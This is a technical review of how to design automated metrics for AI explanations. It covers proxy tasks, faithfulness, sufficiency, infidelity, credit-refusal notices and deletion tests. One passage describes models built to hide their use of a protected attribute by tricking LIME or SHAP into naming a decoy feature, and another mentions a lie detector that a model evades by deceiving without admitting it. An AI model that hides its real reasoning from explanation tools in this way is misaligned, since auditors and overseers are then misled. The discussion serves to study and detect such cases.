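# Automated metrics for AI explanations: how to design the proxy task, and when to prefer a metric to human judgement

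## What automated explanation metrics measure and what a proxy task is

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. A modern model computes its output from thousands or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell why it produced that output just by reading them, so researchers build methods that produce an explanation to go with the output. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that people can understand. They counted 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020.

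There are many methods for explaining AI models, so users need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Researchers can show explanations to people and record what they think or do. They can also use an automated metric, or functionally-grounded metric, which is a score that a program computes without human participants. The program runs a proxy task, a test that stands in for the quality researchers care about. For example, if an explanation lists three words as the reason a model classed a film review as negative, a program can delete those words, run the model again and record how much the output changes.

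Research on explanations relies heavily on such tests. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) draws on eleven surveys of explainable AI (XAI) and reports that the field strongly favours evaluation without people. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues used a language model to sort 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 56% claimed to test whether their explanations match the model being explained, and 11% included a study with users. The percentages are approximate, since the language model agreed with the researchers' reading in 88% of a small set of spot checks.

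### A refused loan with two explanations

A bank turns down a loan application that its model rates as too risky, and the applicant asks why. In some countries the bank has to answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the Reserve Bank of India requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal in writing.

To find the reasons, the bank's data scientists run two widely used methods. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs each through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results; the weights are the explanation. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players according to what each one adds. Here the players are the entries on the application form. Both methods return one number per entry, and the two sets of numbers can conflict.

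For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 of them had often encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations in an online study. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

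A more recent credit study, Pratama and Tseng's *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), found the same kind of conflict in the overall rankings. They built a model from a public set of 32,581 loan applications and used LIME and SHAP to rank the entries by importance. The two methods shared eight of their top ten, but LIME's first entry, owning a home, came eleventh under SHAP. These rankings average over many applicants, so they do not show how often the two methods would give one person different reasons.

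The bank could test which explanation is better in three ways. It could ask its loan officers which one looks more sensible. It could give each explanation to a different group of applicants and compare how many in each group eventually get a loan. Or it could run a test without involving people, by deleting the bankruptcy from the file and running the model again. A fall in the predicted risk would support the explanation in which the bankruptcy counted towards refusal. The three tests can favour different explanations because they measure different things.

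### Four forms of explanation

The form of an explanation determines what a program can test. One example is an applicant described by Pratama and Tseng, a 34-year-old renter with an income of $92,000 who requested $92,000 to fund a business venture. Their model put the chance of default at 94%, far above its cut-off of about 36%. The numbers in the first row below are theirs, and the other examples are invented. A plus sign means a higher risk.

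| Form | What it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A number for each input feature | Loan amount +0.33, income −0.06, loan purpose −0.07 |
| Rationale | A selection of features, without numbers | "Loan amount and renting" |
| Counterfactual explanation | A changed input that would have received a different output | "The model would have approved a request for $20,000" |
| Simple readable model | A set of rules short enough to read in full | "Refuse if the loan exceeds half a year's income and the applicant rents" |

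A program can check the counterfactual in one step, by feeding the altered application to the model. The attribution takes more work to check, because its numbers describe how much each entry matters, not what would happen after a particular change. A readable model may be the model that makes the decision or a small imitation of a larger one. A program can check an imitation by running both models on many applications and counting how often they agree.

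The boundaries between the four types are not exact. Nauta and colleagues do not treat counterfactuals as a separate type, reasoning that they answer a different question in one of the usual formats. Any of the four can also reach the applicant as prose, since companies can now have a language model write the letter from the numbers.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the standard classification of evaluation methods. It has three levels, based on who takes part and how realistic the task is.

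**Application-grounded evaluation** puts real users on the real task. The bank would give refused applicants one explanation or the other and follow them for some months. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, propose a formula for cases of this kind, where an explanation is supposed to help someone obtain a better decision:

score = average over applicants of (follows the advice × benefit from following it)

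The first factor is 1 for an applicant who acts on the explanation and 0 for one who does not. Suppose 100 applicants are advised to halve their debts; 20 manage it, and all 20 then get a loan. Another 100 are advised to ask for a smaller sum; 60 do so, and 30 of them get a loan. If a loan counts as a benefit of 1, the first explanation scores 0.20 and the second 0.30, even though applicants who followed the first were more likely to get a loan. Inspecting the explanations alone would not reveal how many applicants would act on them. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that such an experiment should include explanations written by people as a baseline, which in a bank would mean a letter from an experienced loan officer.

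**Human-grounded evaluation** still uses people, but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can do it. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest several designs. Volunteers might see two explanations of the same loan refusal and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they read an application and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and work out what change to the application would reverse it. An online experiment of this sort takes days and doesn't affect any real loan decisions.

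**Functionally-grounded evaluation** involves no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe it as using a formal definition of interpretability as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. For the refused applicant, a program could replace the loan amount with a typical value and record how far the 94% falls, then do the same for the feature a rival method ranks first. The method whose top feature produces the larger fall gets the higher score. A program could instead count the features in each explanation and give the shorter list the higher score. Either test takes seconds and can run on every application in the bank's records. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this level mainly for kinds of model that earlier studies with people have validated.

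Their examples at this level concern readable models, where the target is ease of understanding. A researcher might show, for example, that a new method produces a model with fewer features than its rivals. Later work most often targets the match between explanation and model instead. A score therefore means little until one knows its target quality, which is the quality the proxy task stands in for.

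A good score is not valuable in itself, either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of language models by changing the prompt, acknowledges that a tool that predicts the answers in its benchmark is not yet useful, because anyone able to run the model could get them directly. The benchmark is valuable only to the extent that its questions resemble those that nobody can check. Counterfactual explanations show how a proxy can fail to resemble its target. Researchers commonly prefer the counterfactual that changes the fewest entries, as a proxy for advice that is easy to follow, but a single change, such as doubling one's income, can be harder than three others. Kenny and colleagues object that explanations chosen this way often contain nothing the applicant can act on, or fail to persuade anyone to try.

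### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Authors often confuse three common target qualities: faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Usefulness is whether the explanation helps someone achieve a purpose, such as an applicant getting a loan or an engineer finding a fault in the model.

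An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Pratama and Tseng gave the attributions for their applicant to a small language model, which wrote a short, fluent account of the risk. It listed age, income and the venture purpose as reasons for the high risk, although all three lowered the risk in the attributions. It also left out the loan amount, by far the largest factor. A loan officer would probably have accepted the account, since a venture loan does sound risky. This is one audited case with one small language model, so it gives no error rate. Pratama and Tseng also compared the text only with the attributions and did not test it on the credit model itself.

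An explanation can also look wrong but be accurate about the model. In the same study, SHAP ranked a previous default sixteenth of seventeen features, which looks like a mistake to a banker. The likelier reason is that the model also received the lender's own credit grade, which already reflected the applicant's history, so the default record added little. An explanation that omits the default may then be accurate about the model but, as Pratama and Tseng point out, mislead the applicant about the decision, which the default affected through the grade.

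Faithfulness does not guarantee usefulness. "You would have received the loan if you were ten years older" may be perfectly true of the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues give counterfactuals that change age or race as their example of an explanation that is faithful and practically useless, because the applicant can do nothing with it. (An auditor looking for discrimination would find the same sentence very useful indeed.)

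An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights reflect nothing of how the model reached its output. A bank could build the equivalent for its loan officers by highlighting income and debt beside correct predictions and the form's reference number beside wrong ones. The builder would have to know in advance which predictions were wrong, but a milder form of the effect doesn't require this. If explanations tend at all to look better when the model is right, they will improve users' decisions, whatever they reveal about the model.

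There is also some experimental evidence that more faithful explanations are not always more helpful. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) discusses a study in which volunteers looked at images with a model's outputs and explanations of those outputs. They then had to predict the model's output on new images or, in one task, use what they had learned from the explanations to tell kinds of leaf apart. The explanations' faithfulness scores poorly predicted how much they helped, and on two of the three image sets, explanations with higher scores tended to help less.

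A claim that an explanation is faithful needs to specify what it is faithful to. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a refusal letter, written by a language model, that gives the length of the requested loan as the main reason. The letter counts as fully faithful because it reproduces the values, signs and ranking of the SHAP attributions, as well as the predicted probability. The check doesn't test whether SHAP described the credit model correctly, so if SHAP had been wrong, the letter would have repeated the error and still scored 100%.

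### Terms that vary between authors

Evaluation without people goes by several names. Doshi-Velez and Kim call it "functionally-grounded", Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues call it "functionality-grounded" in *Unifying VXAI* (2025), and *Explain To Decide* (2023) uses "functional-grounded". "Function-grounded" also occurs. *Unifying VXAI* also uses "human-grounded" for evaluation with experts as well as lay volunteers, which merges the two levels that involve people.

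Nauta and colleagues call faithfulness "correctness", Mucsányi and colleagues call it "soundness", and others call it "fidelity". Plausibility is also called "coherence" or "persuasiveness". The names of individual metrics are even less consistent. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* reports that different papers use the same name for different computations and different names for the same property. Anyone comparing two faithfulness scores has to look up what each program computed.

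"Proxy task" is the most confusing term because it has two established uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim summed up their third level as "No humans, proxy tasks", but other authors use the term for the simplified tasks that people do at the second level. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) uses "proxy" at both levels, and *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) does so in a single sentence. From here on, "proxy task" means a test without people unless the sentence mentions participants.

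The double meaning matters most when reading a much-cited warning, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). The study showed people photographs of meals and an AI system's explanations of its judgements about the fat content. In the proxy task, participants predicted what the system would decide. In the actual task, a separate online study, participants judged the fat content themselves with the system's help. Participants in the proxy task preferred and trusted explanations built from similar examples, while those in the actual task preferred and trusted explanations that listed ingredients. The proxy task therefore did not predict which explanations people would favour in real use. Both tasks had human participants, and Buçinca and colleagues place their proxy task close to the human-grounded level. The experiment is evidence against relying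 on simplified tasks in studies with people, but it did not test any automated metric.

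## How to design a proxy task, from the claim to the score

The designer of an automated metric first decides what the explanation claims about the model and which quality of the explanation matters. They then decide what the program will compare, how it will judge each comparison and how it will combine the results. Finally, they need to know what a worthless explanation would score. Each choice can change which explanation scores best, so two careful designers can build metrics that rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

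### The claim

Suppose a model classifies a film review as negative, and the explanation is the word "dull". This could mean that "dull" is enough by itself to make the model answer "negative". It could also mean that the model would have answered differently without it. If the review also contains "boring", the first claim may be true and the second false.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the form of an explanation does not determine which claim it makes. A rationale has the two readings above. An attribution has at least three: its numbers may predict how much the output will change when each feature changes, only rank the features, or only identify the top few. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and a program can check accuracy only when the claim is definite.

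The same gap appears in research on how models work internally. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: correlations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in one particular case. If researchers can predict from a model's internal numbers whether it will refuse a request, they have found a correlation, but they haven't shown that changing those numbers would make the model refuse. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The study assigned levels partly by verbs such as "encodes", which researchers often use loosely, so the figure reflects wording more than wrong results.

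The claim also determines whether an automated metric is appropriate. If researchers claim that a method helps with a particular application, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend testing it there, or at least with people on a closely related task. An automated metric is enough for a narrower claim, for example that a new algorithm finds shorter rules than competing algorithms.

### The target quality

Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications that introduced an automated metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups by what they compute. They also defined seven qualities that a metric can target. The tests in the last column of the table below are invented examples for a bank that explains loan refusals.

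| Quality | What it requires | A test the bank could run |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The explanation reflects the model's true reasoning | Replace the top-ranked entries and record how far the predicted risk falls |
| Continuity | Similar cases get similar explanations | Change the income by $10 and compare the two explanations |
| Consistency | The same case always gets the same explanation | Run the method 20 times on one application |
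| Parsimony | The explanation is short | Count the entries it lists |
| Plausibility | The explanation matches what people expect | Compare it with entries that loan officers marked in advance |
| Coverage | Every case gets an explanation | Count the refusals for which the method returns nothing |
| Efficiency | The method is fast and works on many models | Time it |

Fidelity (faithfulness) here includes completeness, meaning that the explanation omits nothing important. It is the most common target, tested directly by 18 of the 41 groups, compared with 12 for plausibility, two each for coverage and consistency, and one for efficiency. The variety of fidelity metrics partly reflects the lack of an agreed method, whereas a clock is enough to measure speed, so a large number of metrics doesn't mean that researchers can measure a quality well.

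Dembinsky and colleagues also suggest a rough order of importance. Fidelity comes first, because any explanation would do if it didn't have to be correct. Consistency and continuity come next, then parsimony and plausibility, and finally coverage and efficiency. They acknowledge that the order depends on the use.

A useless explanation can get a perfect score on one quality. A heat map that highlights an entire photograph includes every region that mattered. A method that gives the same one-word reason for every input is perfectly consistent, continuous and short. A designer therefore needs to pair a metric with others on which such explanations would score badly.

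A metric is also a weak test of an explanation method that optimises it. Many methods for finding counterfactuals search for the smallest change that reverses the output. If a researcher then reports that the changes are small, this shows that the search worked, but it is little evidence that the counterfactuals are good.

The quality being measured also determines what access the evaluator needs. An outside auditor who has only a bank's refusal letters can measure how short the explanations are, but not their continuity, because every continuity metric in the review involves altering the input or the model.

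### Comparisons, judging rule and combination

Most tests of faithfulness alter the input and watch the model's score, which is the number it gives to the output under explanation, such as the probability of "negative". Shanklin and colleagues describe these tests with one general formula, the faithfulness functional. (A functional is a rule that takes in a whole function, here the model's score, and returns a single number.)

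Faith(e) = A[ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation and ω is one comparison between the original input and an altered one. The formula has three parts for the designer to fill in:

- **ν, the comparisons**, is the set of altered inputs, with a probability for each.
- **ℓ, the judging rule**, turns the model's scores on the original and altered inputs into a mark for the explanation.
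- **A, the combination**, turns all the marks into one number, usually by averaging.

Shanklin and colleagues add conditions to keep the parts separate. For example, the designer may not choose comparisons based on how the model responds to them, and a better mark on one comparison may never lower the total. They rebuilt eight published metrics in this form, but metrics that retrain the model don't fit it.

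Three of the eight show how much the parts can vary. DeYoung and colleagues introduced sufficiency and comprehensiveness for rationales in 2020. Write s(x) for the model's score on the input x, and R for the rationale:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R deleted)

Low sufficiency is good, because it means that the rationale alone nearly reproduces the original score. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the score drops without the rationale. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, is for attributions:

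infidelity = average over changes I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here I is a change to the input and φ is the list of attributions. The term φ·I is the sum of each feature's attribution times the change in that feature, and it gives the predicted fall in the score. The part in square brackets is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

The table splits these metrics into their three parts, along with faithfulness correlation, another of the eight.

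| Metric | Comparisons | Judging rule | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The input with only the rationale kept | Fall in the score (small is good) | None, as there is one comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | The input with the rationale deleted | Fall in the score (large is good) | None, as there is one comparison |
| Infidelity | Inputs with randomly drawn changes | Squared gap between predicted and actual fall | Average |
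| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random groups of features replaced | Actual fall, paired with the sum of the group's attributions | Correlation |

The metrics in the last two rows look similar but measure different things. Doubling every attribution leaves the correlation unchanged but usually changes infidelity a great deal. Correlation therefore suits the claim that some features matter more than others, and infidelity suits the claim that each attribution is the amount a feature contributes to the output.

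If the comparisons involve removing a feature, the designer also has to choose what replaces it, such as a blank, an average or random noise. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on this choice. Removal can also produce out-of-distribution inputs, which the next section discusses.

The designer must also decide how much to remove. If one method highlights phrases and another highlights single words, deleting the top three items removes more text for the first method and unfairly raises its comprehensiveness score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) avoids this by removing the same number of distinct words from each text for every method. A related problem arises with attributions. Some methods concentrate their weight on a few words and others spread it widely, so a metric that removes words in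 proportion to their weight removes different amounts of information for different methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adjusts each score for the expected loss of information.

DeYoung and colleagues averaged each of their two metrics over rationales containing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, so the designer doesn't have to pick one length. However, a method that finds the most important word and then chooses poorly can get the same average as one that misses that word and then chooses well. Some researchers merge several metrics into a single grade, for example with a weighted sum, but Dembinsky and colleagues found no agreement on how to do so.

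### An example in which two metrics disagree

Suppose a model reads a text containing the words a, b and c. Its score starts at 0.5. It rises by 0.3 if a or b is present, with no extra rise for both, and by 0.1 if c is present. The full text therefore scores 0.9.

| Rationale | Score with only these words | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
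|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| {c} | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| {a, c} | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| {a, b} | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Of the two single words, {a} does better on sufficiency and {c} does better on comprehensiveness. This is because a and b are redundant with each other, so when the program deletes a, the score stays at 0.9 because b is still there. Word c contributes less, but no other word can replace it, so deleting it lowers the score.

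Longer rationales do not remove the conflict. Of the two pairs, {a, c} scores better on sufficiency because b adds nothing once a is included, but {a, b} scores better on comprehensiveness because deleting both words removes the whole 0.3.

Real data contains a lot of redundancy, as with the lender's grade and the default record in Pratama and Tseng's credit model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that redundancy is also common inside neural networks, where several pathways can each produce the same output on their own. A researcher who disables one pathway may see no change and wrongly conclude that it did not contribute to the output.

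Changing the comparisons can reverse a ranking even when the formula stays the same. Suppose one attribution for the three-word text gives 0 to a, 0 to b and 0.1 to c, and a second, the Shapley value, gives 0.15 to a, 0.15 to b and 0.1 to c. Deleting one word at a time lowers the score by 0, 0 and 0.1. The first attribution predicts these falls exactly, so its infidelity is 0, while the second has an infidelity of 0.015. A fourth comparison, which deletes a and b together, lowers the score by 0.3. The first attribution predicts no fall here, so including this comparison raises its infidelity to about 0.023. The second predicts exactly 0.3, so its infidelity drops to about 0.011 and it now ranks higher.

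The judging rule also affects the scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses yes-or-no versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which only record whether the model's answer changes. If the model answers "positive" whenever its score is above 0.5, its answer never changes in the table's examples, because all the altered texts score above 0.5. All four rationales therefore tie.

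Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a different attribution best for the same prediction. Their example is a model with four features and three attributions, where each attribution's top two features serve as its rationale. The attribution with an infidelity of 0, which exactly predicts the effect of every single-feature change, scores worst on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. This happens even though adding a feature never lowers the model's score. The proof establishes only that such reversals are possible, and finding out how often they happen in practice takes measurements on real models.

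Shanklin and colleagues conclude that metrics such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness test different claims rather than measuring one quantity imperfectly. If so, neither a more precise metric nor an average of several would settle the disagreement between them, and the designer has to choose the metric that fits the use. Sufficiency suits someone who wants a short summary of a review that still leads the model to the same answer, while comprehensiveness suits someone who wants to know which words to delete to change the answer. Shanklin and colleagues allow, however, that some choices, such as what replaces a removed feature, may sometimes be a matter of measurement error.

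### Designs to rule out

Some designs are poor for almost any claim. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose three principles for metrics that score attributions of single predictions:

- **Local contextualization:** a metric should not always favour the same explanation for every case.
- **Model relativism:** a metric should not always favour the same explanation when the model changes.
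- **On-manifold evaluation:** a metric should not depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs.

Answer keys often break the first two. When the model is a weighted sum, researchers commonly use its weights as the answer key for every case. Suppose the weights of two features are 0.7 and 0.3, and the metric checks only the order and sign of the attributions. Any explanation that gives both features positive attributions and ranks the first one higher gets full marks. It would also get full marks if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.99 and 0.98, although these are very different models. The weights are a good key if the explanation claims to report them, since they are the same for every case. They are a poor key if it claims to report what each feature contributed to a particular applicant's result, which also depends on the applicant's values.

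The third principle matters because many explanation methods, including LIME, work by altering the input. A metric that also alters inputs at random will tend to favour LIME, because both rest on the same assumption about what importance means. Rawal and colleagues show that for a broad family of such metrics, one can define an explanation method that gets the best possible score by construction, and that LIME is close to that method for one common metric.

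One study tested whether metrics favour correct explanations over false ones. It used models that base their decisions on a protected attribute, such as sex in a German credit dataset, but are built to trick LIME or SHAP into naming a harmless decoy feature instead. The researchers wrote correct explanations that named the protected attribute and false ones that named the decoy, then compared their scores. PGI, a metric that adds noise to the top-ranked features and records the change in output, failed to favour the correct explanations in 3 of 10 tests. PGU, which adds noise to the low-ranked features, failed in 7 of 10.

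Their own metric, AXE, passed all ten. For each case, it finds the real cases in the data that are most similar on the features the explanation ranks highest. It then uses the model's outputs for those cases to predict the model's output for the original case. The explanation scores well if the prediction is right. This method requires no artificial inputs.

However, AXE can give a high score to an explanation that names a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose postcode tracks income perfectly in the data and the model uses only income. An explanation that names postcode would score as well as one that names income, since either feature predicts the output. AXE therefore suits the claim that the named features let someone predict the model's output, but not the claim that the model used them. To separate the two features, an evaluator would need applications in which postcode doesn't track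 income, and would have to make them up if the data contains none. The third principle is therefore a drawback for anyone who wants to know which features the model relies on.

### What a random explanation scores

A score means little unless you know what an uninformative explanation would get. Rawal and colleagues note that such an explanation scores near 0.5 on AXE and near 0 on PGI, so 0.5 is a failing score on AXE but may be a good one on PGI. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation.

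The simplest remedy is to score random explanations of the same size. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* does this by removing the same number of words as the explanations remove, but choosing them at random. In the three-word example, a randomly chosen word averages about 0.17 on sufficiency and 0.03 on comprehensiveness. The rationale {a} scores 0.1 and 0, so it is better than chance on sufficiency and worse than chance on comprehensiveness. If the best possible score is also known, the designer can rescale the metric so that a random explanation gets 0 and the best one gets 1.

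Another baseline keeps the explanation method and randomises the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Neural networks produce similar illusions. The paper gives the example of a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. When 300 sentences from film reviews are passed through the model, a simple classifier trained on its activations still predicts better than chance whether a sentence is positive.

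The paper therefore recommends repeating the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and comparing the results. This shows whether a finding depends on what the model learned. Comparing with random explanations shows only whether a method does better than guessing, and a finding can be far above chance yet no better than what an untrained network gives. Randomising only part of the network, or using a version from partway through training, gives a stricter comparison.

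### A case study: the reasons for refusing credit

US lenders that refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. The rule's official interpretation requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. It does not require the lender to say how a factor counted against the applicant, or to use any one method for selecting the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues use this setting to examine how far the law and an explanation's purpose can determine the design of a metric.

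They examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022 and that the bank later applied to patent. It first groups related entries into factors, so that several measures of credit history become one reason, and then picks a reference profile that the model would approve. It switches the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the refused applicant's and records how much each switch raises the predicted risk. Averaging these effects over every possible order of switching gives each factor's Shapley value. The factors with the largest values go into the notice.

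The procedure generates explanations, but it also implies a metric. Shanklin and colleagues prove that it selects exactly the notices that score highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation. Each comparison replaces a group of the applicant's factors with the reference's values. The judging rule pairs the resulting fall in risk with the share of the notice's reasons that belong to the group, and the combination step computes the correlation across these pairs. A notice therefore scores well if the risk falls more when more of its reasons are replaced.

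The reference should be a profile that only just qualifies for approval. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so the comparison should be with an approved application. One purpose of the law is to show applicants where they fell short, which makes the approval line more relevant than an ideal customer. The official interpretation also gives the example of a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its illustration uses a profile with a favourable value on every entry, at the 75th percentile.

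But the legal part of this argument is weaker than the rest. The official interpretation gives a second example, which compares the applicant with the average of all applicants. The rule allows a reference near the approval line but doesn't require it, so the argument for using one depends mainly on the purpose of the notice.

How to treat factors that act together remains an open question. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which risk is measured on a logarithmic scale. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the risk by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the two interacting factors would lower the risk by 4, more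 than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for existing credit were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

An alternative is to rank each factor by the effect of correcting it alone, but this fails in the opposite case, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors score zero and neither appears in the notice. This is the same redundancy as with words a and b. The law doesn't specify which approach to use. A bank that uses the Shapley value needs to argue that dividing up responsibility matters more in a notice than pointing applicants to the most useful correction. Shanklin and colleagues also leave the judging rule and the combination for future work, so they have justified only part of one metric, even in a closely regulated setting.

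### Whether success on the proxy is informative

A proxy can also stand in for the goal of a whole line of research. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that researchers test such a proxy by imagining they have succeeded on it and asking whether this would make them believe they had made progress on the real goal. If not, they need a different proxy.

The main example is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger model. It represents those numbers as a combination of features from a large set, only a few of which are active at a time, and then approximately rebuilds the original numbers from them. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept a person could recognise. They usually scored sparse autoencoders on reconstruction, which is how accurately the network rebuilds the numbers, and sparsity,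 which is how few features it uses.

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on this work and later judged that it could have progressed much faster. New designs improved the scores. A perfect reconstruction would have been impressive, but nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error would allow anyone to do.

The team learned more from tasks that put the features to use. It had predicted that a classifier built on the features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, which means making a model forget something. Although the features did help researchers discover things they had not been looking for, such as a goal hidden in a model, the team then gave the method a lower priority.

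Nanda and colleagues warn that a proxy can also stop being good. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model when it writes that it should lie would do very well on a test made of such cases, but would fail on a model that deceives without admitting it. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways in which the proxy could differ from the goal.

Joshi and colleagues object that the criterion is circular. Success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations of how the model works that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. A researcher's beliefs can change even when success doesn't rule these out.

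They also use sparse autoencoders as an example. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for speech and one for music. Another could blend the two into new features, undo the blending at the end, and reconstruct the numbers equally well. Requiring sparsity rules out some of these alternatives, but several sparse solutions can still score similarly, so a good score doesn't show that the features are the right ones. Joshi and colleagues say the same problem explains the failure on unfamiliar data, because the training data did not determine which features would carry over. For instance, if tone and topic always change together in the training texts, no method can tell them apart, and the remedy is data in which they vary separately.

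Both groups agree that reconstruction and sparsity scores reveal little, but they differ on how much success on a downstream task proves. The three-word model supports the objection. An attribution that gave no weight to a and b passed every test that deleted one word, and failed only when both were deleted together. Someone who had not thought of redundancy would have had no reason to run that test, and would have become more confident in a wrong explanation. With a large model, nobody can list all the rival explanations or check that every concept varies separately in the data, but a designer can still name the most likely rival and include a comparison on which the two would score differently.

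### Learning good proxies from results

All the approaches so far rely on the designer to reason about which proxy fits which goal. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed learning this from data. They imagined a large table in which each row is a real task, each column is an explanation method, and each cell records how well people did the task with that method. One cell might record how much a small decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30.

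A program could then use matrix factorization, a technique that online shops use to recommend products, to look for patterns in the table. It gives each task and each method a short list of numbers, chosen so that combining a task's list with a method's list reproduces the result in their cell. Tasks with similar lists need similar explanations. The lists could predict which methods would work on a new task, and each number might correspond to a property that matters to users.

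Doshi-Velez and Kim guess that those properties include, for tasks, how much time the user has, how expert the user is, and whether the user needs to understand one decision or the whole model. For methods, they suggest the number of separate pieces of information presented, and whether those pieces are raw measurements or familiar concepts. If the number of pieces turned out to predict how well doctors do under time pressure, counting them would be a good automated metric for explanations used at the bedside, but perhaps a bad one for explanations used by scientists who can study a result for days.

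Each cell is expensive to fill because it requires an evaluation in a real application. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest first testing their guesses in cheaper experiments, in which volunteers do simulated tasks that differ in one property at a time. They also call for shared collections of real problems that include access to people who can judge the results, such as loan cases in which the explanation has to help a lawyer detect discrimination.

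## Removing parts of the input and watching the prediction

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test a fixed selection of features. Deletion and insertion tests remove or restore features gradually, in the order an attribution ranks them, and record the model's output at every step between the complete input and an empty one. Researchers use them mostly on image classifiers, where an attribution scores each pixel and people view the scores as a heat map.

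### How deletion and insertion work

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined both tests in the form that most later work follows. The method it introduced, also called RISE, produces heat maps by covering random parts of a photograph thousands of times and giving a pixel high importance if the model tends to be confident when that pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to compare RISE with other methods without asking people which regions mattered.

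The deletion test has five steps:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the heat map.
2. Run the model on the original photograph and record the probability of the class it predicts.
3. Replace the next batch of pixels in the ranking with a constant value, run the model again and record the new probability for that class.
4. Repeat until no original pixels remain.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

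When the most important pixels are removed first, a good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. The insertion test starts with a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels, most important first, so a larger area is better. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, and removing them one at a time would take as many runs of the model. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) replaces 1.8% of the pixels at a time, which takes 56 runs.

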